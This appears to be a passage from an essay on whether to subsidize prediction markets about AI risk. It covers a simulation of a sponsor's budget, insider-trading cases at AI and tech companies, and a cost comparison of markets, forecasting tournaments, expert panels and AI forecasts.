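A sponsor with a fixed budget also has to divide it. In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen and colleagues simulated a sponsor with one budget for finding evidence, providing liquidity and checking how contracts settled. They made one part of the market ideal at a time and measured how much the overall score improved.

| Part made ideal | Gain if improved first | Gain if improved last |
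|---|---|---|
| Liquidity | 0.37 | 0 |
| Information | 0.09 | 0.33 |

New evidence helped little when high trading costs discouraged traders from acting on it. Once the rest of the market worked well, better information helped a lot, while extra liquidity added nothing. A sponsor who tested research grants alone in a thin market could therefore wrongly conclude that research isn't worth funding.

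Liquidity comes first in this simulation, but the result doesn't show how much to spend on it. Chen and colleagues compared perfect versions of each part, and a perfect order book on AI accidents might cost more than any sponsor has. Their contracts also traded for only 12 days. An AI-risk market that runs for years and depends on evidence nobody has produced yet may need research much earlier.

Choosing all the settings together, including the rule for matching orders, gave an overall score of 4.69, compared with 2.62 when each was tuned separately. The score improved in 37 of 40 simulated worlds. Part of the gain came from the single-price matching that had protected slow traders, which made no difference when there were no slow traders. Chen and colleagues had predicted that good evidence would reduce the need to check settlements, but they did not find this. They also did not compare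 the market with averaging forecasts, so a sponsor can't tell from the simulation whether to open a market at all.

### Paying insiders for secrets

Much of the information a sponsor would want about AI risk is held by a few companies. The post *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* therefore suggests subsidizing markets to keep the public and policymakers informed about what AI labs are doing. Such a subsidy rewards employees for trading on their employer's secrets.

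Employees have already traded on inside information without any subsidy. OpenAI fired one in early 2026 for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, which adds that the exchanges had courted people with inside information. The data company Unusual Whales has flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades around OpenAI events since March 2023, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*. It relied on signs such as account age and bet size, so some of the trades may be innocent.

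In *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*, Drew describes several accounts that bet that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13, 2025. GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them.

The biggest case involves a Google software engineer. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, accuses him of using confidential company data to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket. The bets were on Google's list of the year's most searched people. The Next Web (2026) reports that he staked nearly $1 million against one celebrity finishing top and more than $600,000 against Pope Leo XIV. He also bet on the singer D4vd, who was priced close to zero and won. Prosecutors announced charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering in May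 2026.

These cases show that insiders will trade for modest sums. The four accounts in the GPT-5.2 case averaged a little over $3,000, about what an LMSR with a *b* of $1,000 would pay an employee who could move a 5 percent price to certainty. The secrets the insiders traded on, the release date and the search rankings, became public soon afterward anyway. Chen and colleagues cite the economist Jack Hirshleifer's point that trading early on such news brings private profit but little social value, unlike finding out something that would otherwise stay hidden.

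The hidden test result is the valuable secret, but also the riskiest to trade on. Few people would know it, so the employer could quickly narrow down the suspects, and after the Google case an employee has to fear prosecution as well as dismissal. Even if a large enough subsidy persuaded someone to trade, the sponsor would get only a price, with no document to show a regulator. A confidential reporting channel with legal protection seems better for revealing such results, because the employee can hand over the evidence and explain it.

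Hanson would apply the rules we already use for journalism. Employers may protect secrets through contracts and theft law, and journalists may still try to uncover them. He objects to bans that stop officials from trading but leave them free to talk to reporters. His interviewer raised an objection from the economist Alvin Roth, that a bet can reveal a secret more precisely than a leak to a newspaper. Prosecutors say a US soldier made more than $400,000 on Polymarket by betting on the overthrow of Venezuela's president, and Venezuela's government could have watched the price.

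The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) identifies 152 suspicious accounts in Polymarket's military markets and warns that foreign intelligence agencies can follow such bets as quickly as speculators can. A contract on whether an AI company will disclose a serious security flaw has the same weakness. Attackers who saw its price jump would know to start looking for the flaw before the company had fixed it.

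Sponsors can reduce the danger by choosing contracts carefully. A contract on whether an independent institute will find a certain capability gives outsiders something to research, although the institute's staff could still trade on what they know. A contract on a company's unannounced plans mostly rewards people for stealing confidential information. The LessWrong post adds that the winnings could further enrich people inside the laboratories, who have both the information and the best AI to trade with.

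### A crowd or one team

Whitaker and Mazlish's main objection is that subsidies are an expensive way to buy information. They argue that a subsidy has to pay enough people to make a crowd, while a contract with a forecasting team pays one group. Attracting large trading firms might take profits in the millions.

With a market scoring rule, the payment doesn't grow with the number of traders, but a similar objection still applies. Suppose the answer takes $5,000 of research and ten teams are equally likely to find it first. Each will start only if it expects to earn at least $5,000, so the prize has to be about $50,000. The sponsor could instead hire one team for $5,000, but it would have to know which team to hire and would pay even if the answer was wrong.

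Hanson had answered a similar complaint years earlier, in *Prediction Markets “Fail” To Mooch*. Economists were calling prediction markets a failure wherever noise traders stayed away. He replied that the markets had only failed to provide information for free, and that someone who wants it can pay for it. He conceded that the information may cost more to produce than it is worth to the buyer, in which case nobody should produce it.

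The two positions are compatible, since Hanson explains how a market can work without gamblers, and Whitaker and Mazlish explain why few sponsors would choose one. Whitaker and Mazlish's evidence is that banks hire analysts, governments run intelligence agencies and companies use consultants, while virtually no institution subsidizes a market. These clients usually also want the reasoning behind a forecast and several related forecasts.

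They also doubt that markets are more accurate. In the 2022 US midterm elections, Metaculus, FiveThirtyEight and play-money Manifold all beat Polymarket and PredictIt. Hanson, citing decades of comparisons, says that markets do about as well as polls and committees with similar resources, or substantially better. Much of that evidence comes from elections and company sales, where outcomes are known quickly, and neither side has a comparison on AI accidents.

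| Method | Cost per question | Can insiders contribute? | How someone could distort it | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidized market | $5,500 for six months at $30 a day | Yes, anonymously and for profit | Push the price, which takes little money in a thin market | None, unless the sponsor also pays for evidence |
| Forecasting tournament | $500, if a $50,000 prize fund covers 100 questions | Yes, for a small share of the prizes | Enter false forecasts from several accounts | Optional comments |
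| Panel of superforecasters | Tens of thousands of dollars | Only by invitation, but in confidence | Influence who sits on the panel | Full, with answers to follow-up questions |
| Ten AI forecasts | $80 | Only if the sponsor supplies private documents | Publish misleading pages for the systems to find | Written, with sources |

The $80 is hard to beat when the evidence is public, though ten AI forecasts may be worth only two or three independent ones because their errors are correlated. Chen and colleagues roughly agree. They think the case for a market is strongest when information is costly, scattered among many people and held by people who won't share it for free, and weakest when a sponsor can cheaply ask people who are willing to help.

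According to *Prediction markets and the need for “dumb money”* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, asking people and averaging their answers works pretty well, at least for quantities in a clearly defined range. It fails on things people are bad at guessing, such as the number of eggs the United States produced in 1965. The chance of an AI catastrophe may well be one of those. A market wouldn't obviously do better, since its traders would also have to guess, but a panel can at least show how much its members disagree and why.

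Schwarz thinks organizations act on shared opinion more than on private advice, which gives a public price an advantage over a private report. If everyone in a government can see that the price of a contract on an AI accident has doubled, officials can't easily pretend not to know. Still, he expects most people to prefer asking a chatbot, even a less accurate one, because it can explain the number and answer follow-up questions.

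The value of any of these methods depends on whether the answer could change a decision. Whitaker and Mazlish point out that most people would do the same thing at 60 percent as at 63. Suppose an agency can spend $10 million on a safeguard that would prevent a $500 million accident. The safeguard is worth buying if the risk is above 2 percent. The agency currently estimates the risk at 0.5 percent, and there is one chance in ten that careful research would raise its estimate to 4. It would then buy the safeguard and expect to come out $10 million ahead, so a one-in-ten chance of that makes the research worth about $1 million. That would pay for a panel many times over, even if every other reader got the forecast for free. If the agency already believed the risk was 3 percent, it would buy the safeguard anyway, and learning that the true figure was 4 would be worth nothing to it.
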